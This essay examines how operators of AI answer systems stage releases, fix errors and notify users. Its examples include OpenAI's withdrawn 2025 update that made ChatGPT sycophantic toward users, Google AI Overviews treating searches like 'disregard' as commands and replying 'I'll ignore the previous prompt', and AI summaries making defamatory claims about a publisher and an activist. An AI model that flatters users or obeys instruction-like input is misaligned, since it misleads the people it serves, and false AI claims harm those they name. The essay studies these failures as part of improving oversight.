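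OpenAI reports that the update's offline results generally looked good and that the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's required pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

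OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and its testers' unease. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The release and withdrawal took less than a week:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout was complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives |
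| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Free users had the old version back, and chief executive Sam Altman said paying users would have it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025) |

OpenAI expanded the rollout from the first users to all users in about a day, then spent two days studying the results. If it had paused at 5% of users for those two days, far fewer people would have used the faulty version. But a pause might not have revealed the problem, because the A/B test had already missed it. Keeping a release small for longer helps only if the operator's measurements can detect the fault.

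OpenAI said early on that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

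Testing each change separately can't rule out such interactions. Five changes have 26 possible combinations of two or more, so an operator will rarely test them all. The operator can at least remove one change at a time from the final version, which would show whether any single change was making it worse.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems with reliability, personality, deception or hallucination (making things up), including on testers' judgement when A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

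By 2026, the researchers were using the simulations with GPT-5.4 to predict rates of misbehaviour before they knew the real figures, which goes further than the checks OpenAI described in 2025. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI now gives more weight to testers' doubts, because it did not promise to publish the cases in which those doubts stop a launch.

### When Google took searches for commands

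On Friday, May 22, 2026, complaints spread that AI Overviews were treating some one-word searches as instructions. A search for "disregard" produced the reply "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh" instead of a definition, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026). Words such as "ignore", "remember" and "forget" caused similar problems. The dictionary links were still on the page, but MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) found them below a large blank space.

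It is unclear when the fault began. Futurism reported both that users had started noticing it that week and that it had lasted for more than a week. That Friday afternoon, Google told journalists that a fix would "roll out soon". By the end of the day, it had begun turning off AI Overviews for words such as "disregard", and ordinary definitions returned, according to The Logical Indian's *Google Fixed The Viral AI Search Bug Fast* (2026). The correction could therefore have taken anywhere from less than a day to more than a week.

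Many people blamed the Search redesign that Google had announced three days earlier, but Google said the redesign was unrelated. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave a fuller explanation in a podcast on June 26 (PPC Land, 2026). She said Google had been extending its AI definitions to many more words and languages, and the system treated some of the new words as commands instead of words to define.

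A small live release would probably have been a poor way to find this fault. 9to5Google's *Google’s AI Overviews break the dictionary when you use words like ‘disregard’* points out that few people were likely to search for the words that triggered it. But the words newly covered by the expansion were obvious test cases, and Google could have tried each one before launch, starting with verbs that also work as commands.

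Trying each word once would not have been enough. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reports that, in a private browser window, one attempt returned a proper definition and another showed the fault. A fault that appears half the time will escape a single attempt half the time, but it will escape five independent attempts only about 3% of the time. The attempts also need to cover different devices and accounts. Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026) reports that its reporter could reproduce the fault on a phone but not on a computer, and that a colleague saw it on a work account but not a personal one.

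Google seems to have fixed the particular words more thoroughly than the underlying confusion. Three weeks later, a search for "you mean a lot to me" produced the reply "the feeling is mutual" (Mehta, 2026, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*). In October, an AI Overview still responded to an apparent typo by calling the search a "message" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*).

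Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*, reports that in November Google began showing the full AI Overview for all definition searches, without requiring a click on "Show more". Readers are now less likely to miss a qualification at the end, but they will also see more of any mistake.

Reid said that medical and financial queries get extra checks before launch. It makes sense to test most where mistakes do the most harm, and a missing definition of "disregard" harms almost nobody. Still, a harmless fault can be an early sign of a wider weakness. If a system mistakes one kind of search for a command, the operator should check whether it does the same with questions about health.

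### Which results should stop a release?

Satisfaction and usage are easy to measure, and both can rise while answers get worse. OpenAI's A/B tests measured users' ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how they used the product. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Reid's most important measures for Search include whether people are more satisfied and whether they come more often. Reid was talking about the product as a whole, so Google may use other measures to approve a release.

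Removing AI Overviews entirely did not change how satisfied people were in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, so a satisfaction survey is unlikely to detect a small rise in errors. Usage can also be misleading, because someone who gets a useless answer may search again, which counts as extra use.

Suppose readers prefer a new version because it is friendlier, but its error rate is 11% instead of 9%. If a right answer again earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the value of 1,000 answers falls from 100 points to −100 (890 − 110 × 9). An operator that looked only at preferences would release the new version anyway.

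Accuracy has to be able to stop a release, but in early 2025 OpenAI used its tests for hallucination mainly to track progress. For a search system, sensible stop conditions might be:

- Experts find more errors than in the old version, by more than a margin fixed in advance.
- A targeted test produces a dangerous answer, such as a wrong dose, that the old version did not give.
- Complaints per million answers rise well above those from people still using the old version.
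- Experienced testers think something is wrong, even if they can't say exactly what.

The operator could also stop the release if user satisfaction falls, but it should not disregard any of the conditions on the list because satisfaction rises. Doing so could repeat OpenAI's mistake of letting users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts.

Too many conditions for stopping a release would block good releases. If an operator runs four statistical checks at each of five steps, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The operator can set stricter limits for each check, or pause and investigate after most alarms. If a dangerous answer is confirmed, the operator should roll back the release immediately.

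### The cost of waiting

A staged release delays the benefits when the new version is better. Suppose a change would cut the error rate from 9% to 8% on 100 million queries a day. Limiting it to 1% of users for two days would lead to about 2 million wrong answers that an immediate full release would have prevented.

Now suppose that one release in 20 has a serious fault that spoils an extra 20% of answers, and that the operator takes two days to find and reverse it. If every release went to everyone immediately, each such fault would cause 40 million wrong answers, or an average of 2 million per release. A two-day trial at 1% would prevent nearly all of them, so its benefits and harms would be roughly equal.

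A shorter trial would be better. A fault that spoils 20% of answers would cause 200,000 errors a day even if the change applied to only 1% of answers, so a competent operator could find it within hours. A longer trial makes sense if the possible faults are rarer or more harmful than the errors the change would fix. An urgent repair to a dangerous answer may need to reach everyone at once.

Staging also tests the change on people who never volunteered, and users of AI Overviews can't turn the feature off. But an immediate full release does the same to everyone, so staging exposes fewer people to the same risk. To share that risk fairly, the operator can choose a new random group for each release, so that the same people or countries don't always go first.

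Early trials with volunteers, like those OpenAI proposed, solve the problem of consent. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than most users, so their reactions can't replace those of a random sample. For questions where a mistake could injure someone, the live group can keep getting the old version's answers until experts finish testing the new ones.

### Faults that appear later

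A staged release can't catch faults that appear after it ends, when a web page changes or people start asking something new. According to Fortune (2024), Google blamed "generally very uncommon queries" for the odd answers its live tests missed in 2024. Answers can also become wrong as time passes. Mehta recalls that AI Overviews once told some users it was still 2024 after the year had ended.

The group kept on the old version helps separate these causes. If errors rise only among people using the new version, the release probably caused them. If errors rise equally in both groups, the pages or the queries have probably changed, and a rollback won't help. To check a single wrong answer, the operator can run the same query on the old version and see whether it makes the same mistake.

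Some faults are caused by both a release and a later event outside the system. A new version may give forum posts more weight than the old one did, but do no visible harm until someone plants a false post weeks later. A rollback would then remove the error, even though the release had looked safe until that point.

Faults can appear after the release is complete, so the operator has to keep testing. Rerunning the 100,000 most popular queries every day would add only 0.1% to a daily load of 100 million. Software could compare each day's answers with the previous day's and send changed facts to a person. It would have to compare facts rather than wording, because Google's summaries are almost never worded identically on different days.

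A new query has no earlier answer to compare against, so the first people to read the response have to depend on the system's confidence threshold and choice of sources.

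## How are errors removed, and who must remove them?

An operator that learns of a wrong answer can block the summary for that query, change which sources the system may use, change the model or its instructions, or withdraw the feature. The quickest fixes tend to cover the fewest cases. The error can also return, because people word the same question in many ways and the system keeps writing new answers. German courts have begun to decide how much of this work the law requires operators to do.

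### Where to make the repair

To block a query, the operator adds it to a list of searches that return only links. This can take effect within hours, as when Google turned off AI Overviews for "disregard", and it affects almost nothing else. But it covers only the wordings on the list. Suppose 5,000 people an hour ask a question that the system always gets wrong, and 40% of them use one of three common wordings. Blocking those three still leaves 3,000 exposures an hour, or 216,000 over 72 hours instead of 360,000. The operator could block every query with the same meaning, but software would have to identify those queries, and it would miss some and block others by mistake.

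If the error comes from a false page, the operator can stop using that page. This protects people however they word the question, and it can be quick for a single page. A rule about a whole class of pages, such as satire, takes longer because it changes the answers to many unrelated questions and needs testing first. The error returns if another site has copied the page. Changing the sources doesn't help when the model misreads a good one. Google named the wrong river near Goldsboro after finding the right tourism website, so dropping that website would have removed a good source without fixing the cause.

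Changing the model or its instructions can address the cause of an error, but it can also alter every other answer. New instructions are quick to add. OpenAI, for example, changed ChatGPT's system prompt on the day it found its April 2025 update faulty. Retraining takes longer and calls for a staged release. A later change may undo either repair. In Moon's experiments, an instruction to keep replies short removed nearly all the caution that training had added.

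Withdrawing the feature stops the error however users phrase their questions, but it also removes all the good answers. If the operator restores the feature without fixing the cause, the error can return.

An operator can also filter claims instead of queries. Software checks each finished summary and withholds it if it contains the known false claim, whatever the reader typed. This is harder than matching a query against a list, because the filter has to recognise the claim when it is worded differently.

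New wording also makes it difficult to tell whether a repair has worked. An operator that checks once and finds no error may just have been lucky. Suppose a system writes 1,000 new summaries a day about a company, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of repeating an old false claim. The claim then has about a 10% chance of reappearing on any given day and about a 95% chance within a month.

### The liver test summaries

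In January 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for a person's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Readers could wrongly conclude that their results were healthy, and doctors warned that this might delay diagnosis or treatment.

Google removed the AI Overviews for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. The Guardian then searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", where "lft" stands for liver function test, and at first still got AI Overviews, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. TechCrunch tried the same variations a few hours after the Guardian published its story and got none, TechBriefly (2026) reports. The original queries still showed no AI Overviews two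 days after the story, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026).

The reworded queries escaped the first repair, but only briefly. The order of events suggests that Google was blocking queries as journalists named them, but outsiders can't confirm this. Google told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals and that it acts when summaries lack context or fall short of its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Android Authority noted that the removals covered only specific phrases, not health searches as a whole. That September, summaries still appeared for almost all the questions in the HealthBench audit.

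The numbers lacked context, so adding a sentence that told readers to use the range printed on their own lab report might have helped them more than blocking the summary. Without a summary, readers see links and excerpts, which may give the same numbers without context. In Hu and colleagues' audit of baby care and pregnancy searches, Google's featured snippets lacked medical safeguards even more often than its summaries did.

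### Apple's false headlines

In December 2024, an AI summary on iPhones turned a BBC news alert into the headline "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", but Mangione, a murder suspect, had not shot himself. The same feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison (2024), a software developer, described both mistakes and concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review.

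The BBC complained to Apple that month. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Critics thought this did too little, because labelling a false headline would not correct it. On January 16, 2025, about a month after the complaint, news broke that Apple would turn off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

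Apple had few fixes narrower than suspending the summaries. It couldn't block a query, because nobody had typed one, and changing the sources wouldn't have helped, because the original alerts were accurate. Willison understood that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple had to change the software on each phone. The suspension came first in a test version of iOS 18.3, so people using the ordinary version waited more than a month for the correction.

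Apple called the suspension temporary. For future summaries, it would add a message that the feature was still in testing and could make errors, print the summaries in italics, and let people turn them off for a particular app from the lock screen, according to Silicon Republic. The italics address the BBC's complaint that Apple's mistakes appeared under the BBC's name. None of these changes makes a summary more accurate or shows readers which ones to doubt.

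### A publisher accused of running a scam

The most detailed court ruling on AI Overviews so far concerns two related publishers in Munich, one of which runs the online bookshop Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the autocomplete feature offered to add the German word for "scam". The judgment of LG München I (2026), a regional court in the city, describes what happened when people accepted that suggestion:

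| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 20 | An AI Overview began "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It tied the shop to other companies and to subscription traps, and told readers not to pay unjustified demands |
| January 26 | A differently worded summary again answered "Yes", and added unexpected invoices after phone calls |
| February 2 | The publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form |
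| February 10 | The same search produced a text that was similar in its main points |
| February 24 | Google asked for more information |
| April 23 | The court held a hearing |
| May 28 | The court granted most of the injunction |

By the time of the ruling, new versions of the summary included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This was better than no answer, because it alerted people to the real problem and cleared the publisher. Google attributed the change to a machine-learning update.

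The system had mixed up similar companies. Both January summaries cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers. The publishers provided a sworn statement that they had no connection with the companies named in the summaries, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

### Whose statement was it?

German law treats a company that makes a statement differently from one that only helps people find someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine does not have to act against an unlawful page until someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule covered AI Overviews and that the publishers' complaint had not shown an obvious violation. The Munich court rejected this and held Google directly liable.

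The summaries were Google's own words. Their "Yes" answers, headings and closing advice did not come from the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and alone controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the results.

The court gave more weight to the claims themselves. No linked page connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of often changing their names, so these claims originated in Google's summary.

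The last ground is that the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, people would have no remedy for a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove.

The 2018 rule was also based on the idea that nobody could use the internet without search engines. The court replied that links already make the internet usable and that an AI summary is an optional extra.

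At the hearing, Google argued that readers could check the links and knew they shouldn't blindly trust AI. The court compared the summary to a newspaper's front page. German law lets people who read only a headline take it at face value if it makes sense by itself, and a publisher is liable for it even if the article inside corrects it. The summary was complete by itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link. Evidence that readers rarely open a cited source supports the court's view of them.

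The court also thought that Google could compare its summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, whereas a search engine can't investigate whether other people's websites are accurate. It found that Google had not made this comparison even after the publishers complained. Because they had complained, the court left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint, but it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

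Comparing the text with its sources would not have settled everything. Some accusations, such as the claim that the shop ignored written inquiries, may have come from customers' reviews. The court still treated them as Google's statements because Google had reworded them. Since they were damaging, Google had to show that they were probably true, and anonymous reviews were not enough. The ruling therefore covers some claims that have a source but no proof, as well as invented ones.

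### Why deleting the text wasn't enough

Google argued that the publishers no longer needed an injunction because the false summaries had disappeared. The court disagreed for two reasons. Google had not signed a binding promise to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims, which is the usual way to end such a dispute in Germany. Even by Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would produce the claims again.

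The January 26 text shared little wording with the January 20 text but repeated its main accusation, and a similar text appeared on February 10. Removing one exact text would have missed the next. The court also refused to tie its order to particular search terms. The order prohibits the listed claims as they appeared in the two summaries, so blocking one query would be a weak way to comply. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000.

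The publishers won only in part. They failed to stop the claim that they worked with a particular debt collection agency, because the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers' sworn statement did not cover it. They also objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court found no such statement in either summary and thought readers might at most infer it. This is puzzling because the first summary, as reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of a known scheme that does both. Google must pay 80% of the court costs, and each publisher 10%.

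The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which orders Google to stop but awards no damages. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said in June it would appeal. The copy of the judgment in Bavaria's official database lists no appeal decision. Google repeated in a statement to The Decoder (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026) that its summaries reflect what is on the web and that people can "dig deeper and verify". The court had already rejected both arguments.

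### Frankfurt and Berlin

A Frankfurt court had considered AI Overviews eight months earlier, on September 10, 2025, in a surgeon's case under competition law. It accepted that a false summary could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided for Google. A perfume maker had complained that AI Overviews mentioned its brands alongside cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The court found that Google wasn't using the brands to advertise its own goods or services, which the trademark claim required. The worst claims in the Munich case matched no search result, but SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) points out that each statement in the Berlin summaries linked to a matching result and that the content stayed close to the ordinary results.

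SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, therefore thinks the two rulings can stand together. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from the firm Grünecker, finds a sharper conflict, because the Berlin judges assumed that users recognise a summary of other people's pages and the Munich judges assumed that users take it as Google's answer. The difference would matter most when a summary faithfully repeats a false accusation from a single website. Google might be liable on the Munich view because it put the accusation in its own words, but might escape liability on the Berlin view because every statement had a matching source. However, a trademark case is a poor guide to defamation, since it doesn't depend on whether a statement is true.

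The Federal Court of Justice may soon give a clearer answer. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, counts the Munich ruling among several German decisions that hold companies responsible for what their AI produces. Another, from Hamburg, concerned something a chatbot made up. A third, from Hamm, was decided under unfair-competition law, and the losing side may appeal it to the federal court. A federal ruling in the Hamm case would not directly settle the Munich one, but lower courts would probably follow its reasoning.

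### Defamation suits in the United States

In the main current US case, no court has gone as far as Munich's. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025, seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land. He alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations against him, a criminal record and a role in the January 6, 2021, riot at the US Capitol. The case concerns Google's chatbots at least as much as its search summaries.

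Starbuck alleges that he first posted about the problem in December 2023, tagging Google and its chief executive, and that a Google employee contacted him the same day. He says the employee wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He also alleges that his letters reached Google's legal department in July and August 2025. The lawsuit lists 22 false statements, all dated from August 14 to October 17, after those letters. Google has said publicly that most of the claims concern errors in Bard, its first chatbot, that it addressed in 2023.

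On July 24, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware court assumes the factual allegations are true and considers only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win. Google had also agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory. So the judge did not decide whether Google is liable, or even whether the statements appeared as Starbuck describes.

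The reach of such an error is hard to measure from outside. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI reported giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objects that he can hardly rely on this figure while arguing that the same AI makes things up, and the objection seems fair. A chatbot has no obvious access to the number, but Google may have records that show it. Starbuck also relies on the AI's output for his claim that Google deliberately biased it against him. The judge declined to rule out that claim before the two sides had exchanged evidence (Claims Journal, 2026).

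Public figures who sue for defamation in the United States must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the question becomes what the company knew. Complaints could be important evidence, because a company that keeps showing a false claim after repeated warnings can't easily say it didn't know. The publishers in Munich did not have to prove fault to get their injunction.

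Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most lawsuits over content that other people provide. *Can AI Libel You?* (Hoover Institution, 2026) argues that the law doesn't cover text a company's own AI generates, and discusses whether many expensive lawsuits could follow. Settlements may keep courts from deciding the main questions. Starbuck, for example, also sued Meta over similar claims, and they settled in August 2025, after which he advised the company on bias in AI.

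### Would liability silence useful answers?

If every false statement can lead to a lawsuit, operators may stop answering questions about people and businesses. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says About You*, expects answer engines to stop naming businesses they could confuse with others. A small company with a common name might then disappear from AI answers. Grünecker also warns that liability for every generated response could encourage companies to remove too much.

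The rule for abstaining shows when this would happen. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the reader and a wrong one does 9 points of harm, so the best threshold is 90%. The operator earns only a tenth of the benefit, or 0.1 points, through advertising and loyalty. If it pays for none of the harm, it does best by always answering. If it pays for all of the harm, its threshold rises to 9 ÷ (0.1 + 9), or about 99%, and it will withhold many answers that would help readers on balance. It would choose 90% only if it paid for a tenth of the harm, the same as its share of the benefit.

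Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible. The court replied that Google had given no evidence for this and that people would still have the ordinary search results. The second point is stronger for a business that ranks well in those results, where searchers can still find it, than for one that few people would scroll down to.

If operators had to correct errors only after a complaint, they would be under less pressure to withhold answers. They would pay only for errors they failed to correct, which would give them a strong reason to act quickly. But someone has to discover the error first. A business may not know why customers have stopped calling, since few owners regularly search for their own name with the word "scam".

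Complaints can also get accurate warnings removed. A real swindler could report one, and removing it would cost the operator less than proving it. Suppose 100 companies complain that a summary called them fraudulent, and 20 of them are. An operator that removes every disputed summary protects 80 honest companies but hides 20 warnings from future victims. Somebody has to examine the evidence to keep those warnings. The court's decision to place the burden of proof on Google makes this problem worse, although it also let the publishers win without disproving every vague accusation.

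The second version of the Munich summary suggests that an AI system can be cautious without refusing to answer. Google's system still answered the question, and it told readers that the publisher was not the company they should worry about.

### What the rulings ask of an operator

The Munich dispute might never have reached court if Google had handled the first complaint better. The lawyers wrote to an address that could not process complaints, and 22 days passed before Google asked for more information. If only five people an hour had seen the false claim, it would have been seen 2,640 times during that delay. An operator could forward complaints from any official address to the people who review them, and ask for missing details on the first day. It could also hide the disputed claim during the review, since losing one sentence about a company for a few days rarely hurts readers much.

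The operator should keep a record of what it showed, because the text changes and the person complaining may be unable to reproduce it a day later. The publishers had to use saved copies to prove that the summaries had appeared, and the court did not decide whether Google was allowed to plead ignorance of its own system's output. With a log, reviewers could look up the exact text, its source pages and roughly how many people saw it.

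Reviewers can then compare the claim with its sources, first checking whether the cited page mentions the person or company. In the Munich case, this would have exposed the problem in minutes, because the law firm's article was about somebody else. Software could run the same check on every accusation before anyone sees it. Such automated checks were fairly reliable in Xu and colleagues' audit, though accusations involving similar names may be harder to check.

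A page can support a claim without proving it, as the court's treatment of customer reviews showed. For serious accusations, the operator should also set a high confidence threshold or report only what its sources establish. "Some customers complain about late deliveries" is much easier to defend than "the company is known for dubious practices".

After a repair, the operator needs to test that the error stays gone. It should try many wordings of the query, including those that autocomplete suggests, since its own product sends people to them. It should also generate a new answer for each attempt and look for the claim in any phrasing. If the claim still appears in one summary in ten, 29 independent attempts have a 95% chance of finding it. If it appears in one in a hundred, the same chance requires about 300 attempts. A few dozen clean results are therefore weak evidence that the error is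 gone from a popular search.

The operator can then add a test for each corrected error to a permanent set, and run the set after every model update and at regular intervals in between, because the web pages also change. Clean results cannot prove that a claim will never return, but they would make it less risky for the operator to sign the kind of binding promise that Google did not give the Munich publishers.

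## Should people who saw the error be told?

Removing a wrong answer protects people who haven't seen it yet, but doesn't help those who have already read it. Someone who read the wrong dose of a drug on Monday may still take it on Wednesday, even if the operator fixed the answer on Tuesday. To prevent that, the correction has to reach them before they take the drug, and they have to believe it.

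### Why a correction doesn't erase an error

People often keep relying on information after they learn that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) tested it on 81 students, who read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. Most read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet. Some of these students later read that the closet had been empty, and some of those also read about gasoline-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

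The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Johnson and Seifert counted the answers that fitted the story about the closet:

| What the students read | Average number of answers that fitted the closet story |
|---|---|
| Flammable materials in the closet, with no correction | 4.32 |
| The same, then that the closet was empty | 4.14 |
| The same, then that the closet was empty and there were signs of arson | 2.60 |
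| Only the signs of arson, with no mention of flammable materials | 2.10 |

The plain correction made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. The correction that supplied another cause worked much better. Johnson and Seifert suggest that people need a cause to make sense of the fire, so they keep using the false one until they have a replacement. A notice that says only "our earlier answer was wrong" would also leave people without a replacement, so it should give the right answer too.

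Later research is more encouraging about corrections in general. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small effect after it was corrected (a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation). An earlier analysis of 65 results, *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018), found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief overall (a correlation of 0.35), but a much weaker one for real-world falsehoods (0.14) than for ones invented for an experiment (0.48).

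A wrong search answer may fall between the two. It is real, but a reader who learned a wrong drug dose an hour ago is less attached to it than to a political belief held for years.

Researchers still disagree about whether correcting science misinformation works. In their reply to a critique by Butler and colleagues, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their finding that attempts to correct it fail on average. Butler and colleagues argue that such corrections do work.

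Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the falsehood, which is a reason for the operator to send the notice itself instead of leaving it to fact-checkers. But they also found that corrections work less well after a delay or when people thought the original source was credible, and both will often be true of a search engine's mistakes.

### How many people see the correction

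The best evidence on reach comes from Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X write corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note only after raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) covers 237,180 posts and their reposts from October 2022 to June 2024. Notes reduced further reposts by 61.2% compared with similar posts that had no note.

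But the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, and on average a post received half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within 6.25 hours. Notes therefore reduced total reposts by only 14.9%. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared after two hours.

None of these figures gives the share of viewers who saw both a false post and its note. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites earlier findings that about 80% of a post's engagement comes before its note appears. If views follow the same pattern, about four in five viewers of a corrected post saw it without the correction. Laprevotte also cites a finding that X never shows a note on 91% of the posts for which someone has proposed one, though some of those posts are accurate and don't need one.

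Notes also roughly doubled the odds that authors deleted their posts. Deletion stops the falsehood from spreading, but it also removes the place where earlier readers might have seen the correction.

An AI can respond faster than a crowd. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Only 968 of the posts ever displayed a crowd-written note, and 55 of those displayed it before the first user asked Grok. But a chatbot's quick correction can be wrong, and a notice would then send the new mistake to everyone who saw the old one.

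X also notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to a post before it got a note, but only after the note has been up for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). If the note took the median time to appear, the notification would come about 42 hours after the post. In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs X, said it would start sending these users direct messages, which are harder to overlook, but gave no date. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company similarly notifies "some people" who reposted, commented on or requested a note for a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads.

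### Facebook's Covid notices

Facebook tried something closer to a recall in April 2020, when it began showing messages to people who had liked, reacted to or commented on harmful false posts about Covid-19 that it had since removed. The messages linked to a World Health Organization page debunking common myths, according to the company's account (Rosen, 2020, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed*).

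Many recipients of Facebook's messages didn't understand why they were getting them. A Facebook product manager told Fast Company, as quoted by Android Community, that "there wasn't a clear link" between the message and the post they had interacted with. In December 2020 Facebook replaced the messages with notifications that led to a thumbnail of the removed post, the reason it was false and a record of how the person had engaged with it.

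Rosen gives no figures on whether either version changed what people believed. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook to alert users exposed to coronavirus misinformation*, the campaign group Avaaz, which had pressed Facebook to send such notices, commissioned a study suggesting that corrections could cut belief in misinformation by 50% to 61%. That study did not test Facebook's vague first messages, which were probably less effective.

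Notifying only people who interact with a post also leaves out most of its audience. Avaaz examined 104 false posts that had been shared 1.7 million times and viewed 117 million times (WGCU News (2020)), or about one share for every 69 views. Counting likes and comments would include more people, but many view a post without interacting with it. Facebook objected that the sample was not representative.

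### What carries over to a private answer

An AI Overview appears to one person, often in wording that nobody else will see, and then disappears. Other people can't attach a correction to it, as they can to a false social media post that stays in one place, so the operator has to find the people who saw the error.

The operator may be better placed than a social network to tell people who saw the error. Reading a search answer leaves no like or comment, but if the operator logs who saw each answer, it can notify even people who only read it.

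Assistants can reach people more easily. If a chatbot keeps a user's old conversations, its operator could attach a correction to the mistaken reply, where the user would see it when they return to the conversation. A phone could replace a false notification summary that its owner hasn't yet dismissed.

As of December 2026, no AI search product or major assistant appears to notify people who received a wrong answer, keep a public log of corrected answers, or bring up its own old mistakes in later conversations. A small product may do so without publicity. Chatbots often admit an error when a user points it out, but that doesn't inform users who haven't noticed it.

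AI companies sometimes explain famous failures, as Google did after its AI answers advised eating rocks and OpenAI did after an update that made its model flatter users. Those explanations don't let people check whether an answer they received last month was wrong. Google's documentation on the accuracy of its AI answers is for website owners, not for people who search.

### When is a notice worth sending?

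A notice is useful if the error could do serious harm, the reader can still avoid that harm, and the correction is very likely to be right. A simple formula combines the three:

value of a notice = harm if the reader acts on the error × chance that the notice prevents it × (2q − 1)

Here q is the probability that the correction is right. The last part assumes that a wrong correction does as much harm as a right one prevents, so the net effect is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. A notice is worth nothing when q is 50%, and when q is 99% it is worth 98% of what it would be if the correction were certain to be right.

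The operator should send the notice if its value is greater than its cost in attention and worry. The figures below are only illustrations. They use the same points as the rule for abstaining, where a right answer to an ordinary question is worth 1, and assume that each notice costs its recipient 0.1 points and that the correction is 99% certain:

| Error | Harm | Chance that the notice prevents it | Value | Send? |
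|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug dose, one day later | 99 | 10% | 9.7 | Yes |
| Wrong drug dose, one month later | 99 | 0.1% | 0.097 | No, narrowly |
| False accusation of a crime | 999 | 1% | 9.8 | Yes |
| Wrong year for a museum's founding | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | No |

For the drug dose, speed matters most. Many recipients will have searched out of curiosity or already taken the drug, but a notice on the first day is still worth 97 times its cost. Waiting 24 hours after a note appears, as X does, would lose much of that value. If people take the drug every day for years, a notice can still prevent harm months later, so the operator should send one even that late.

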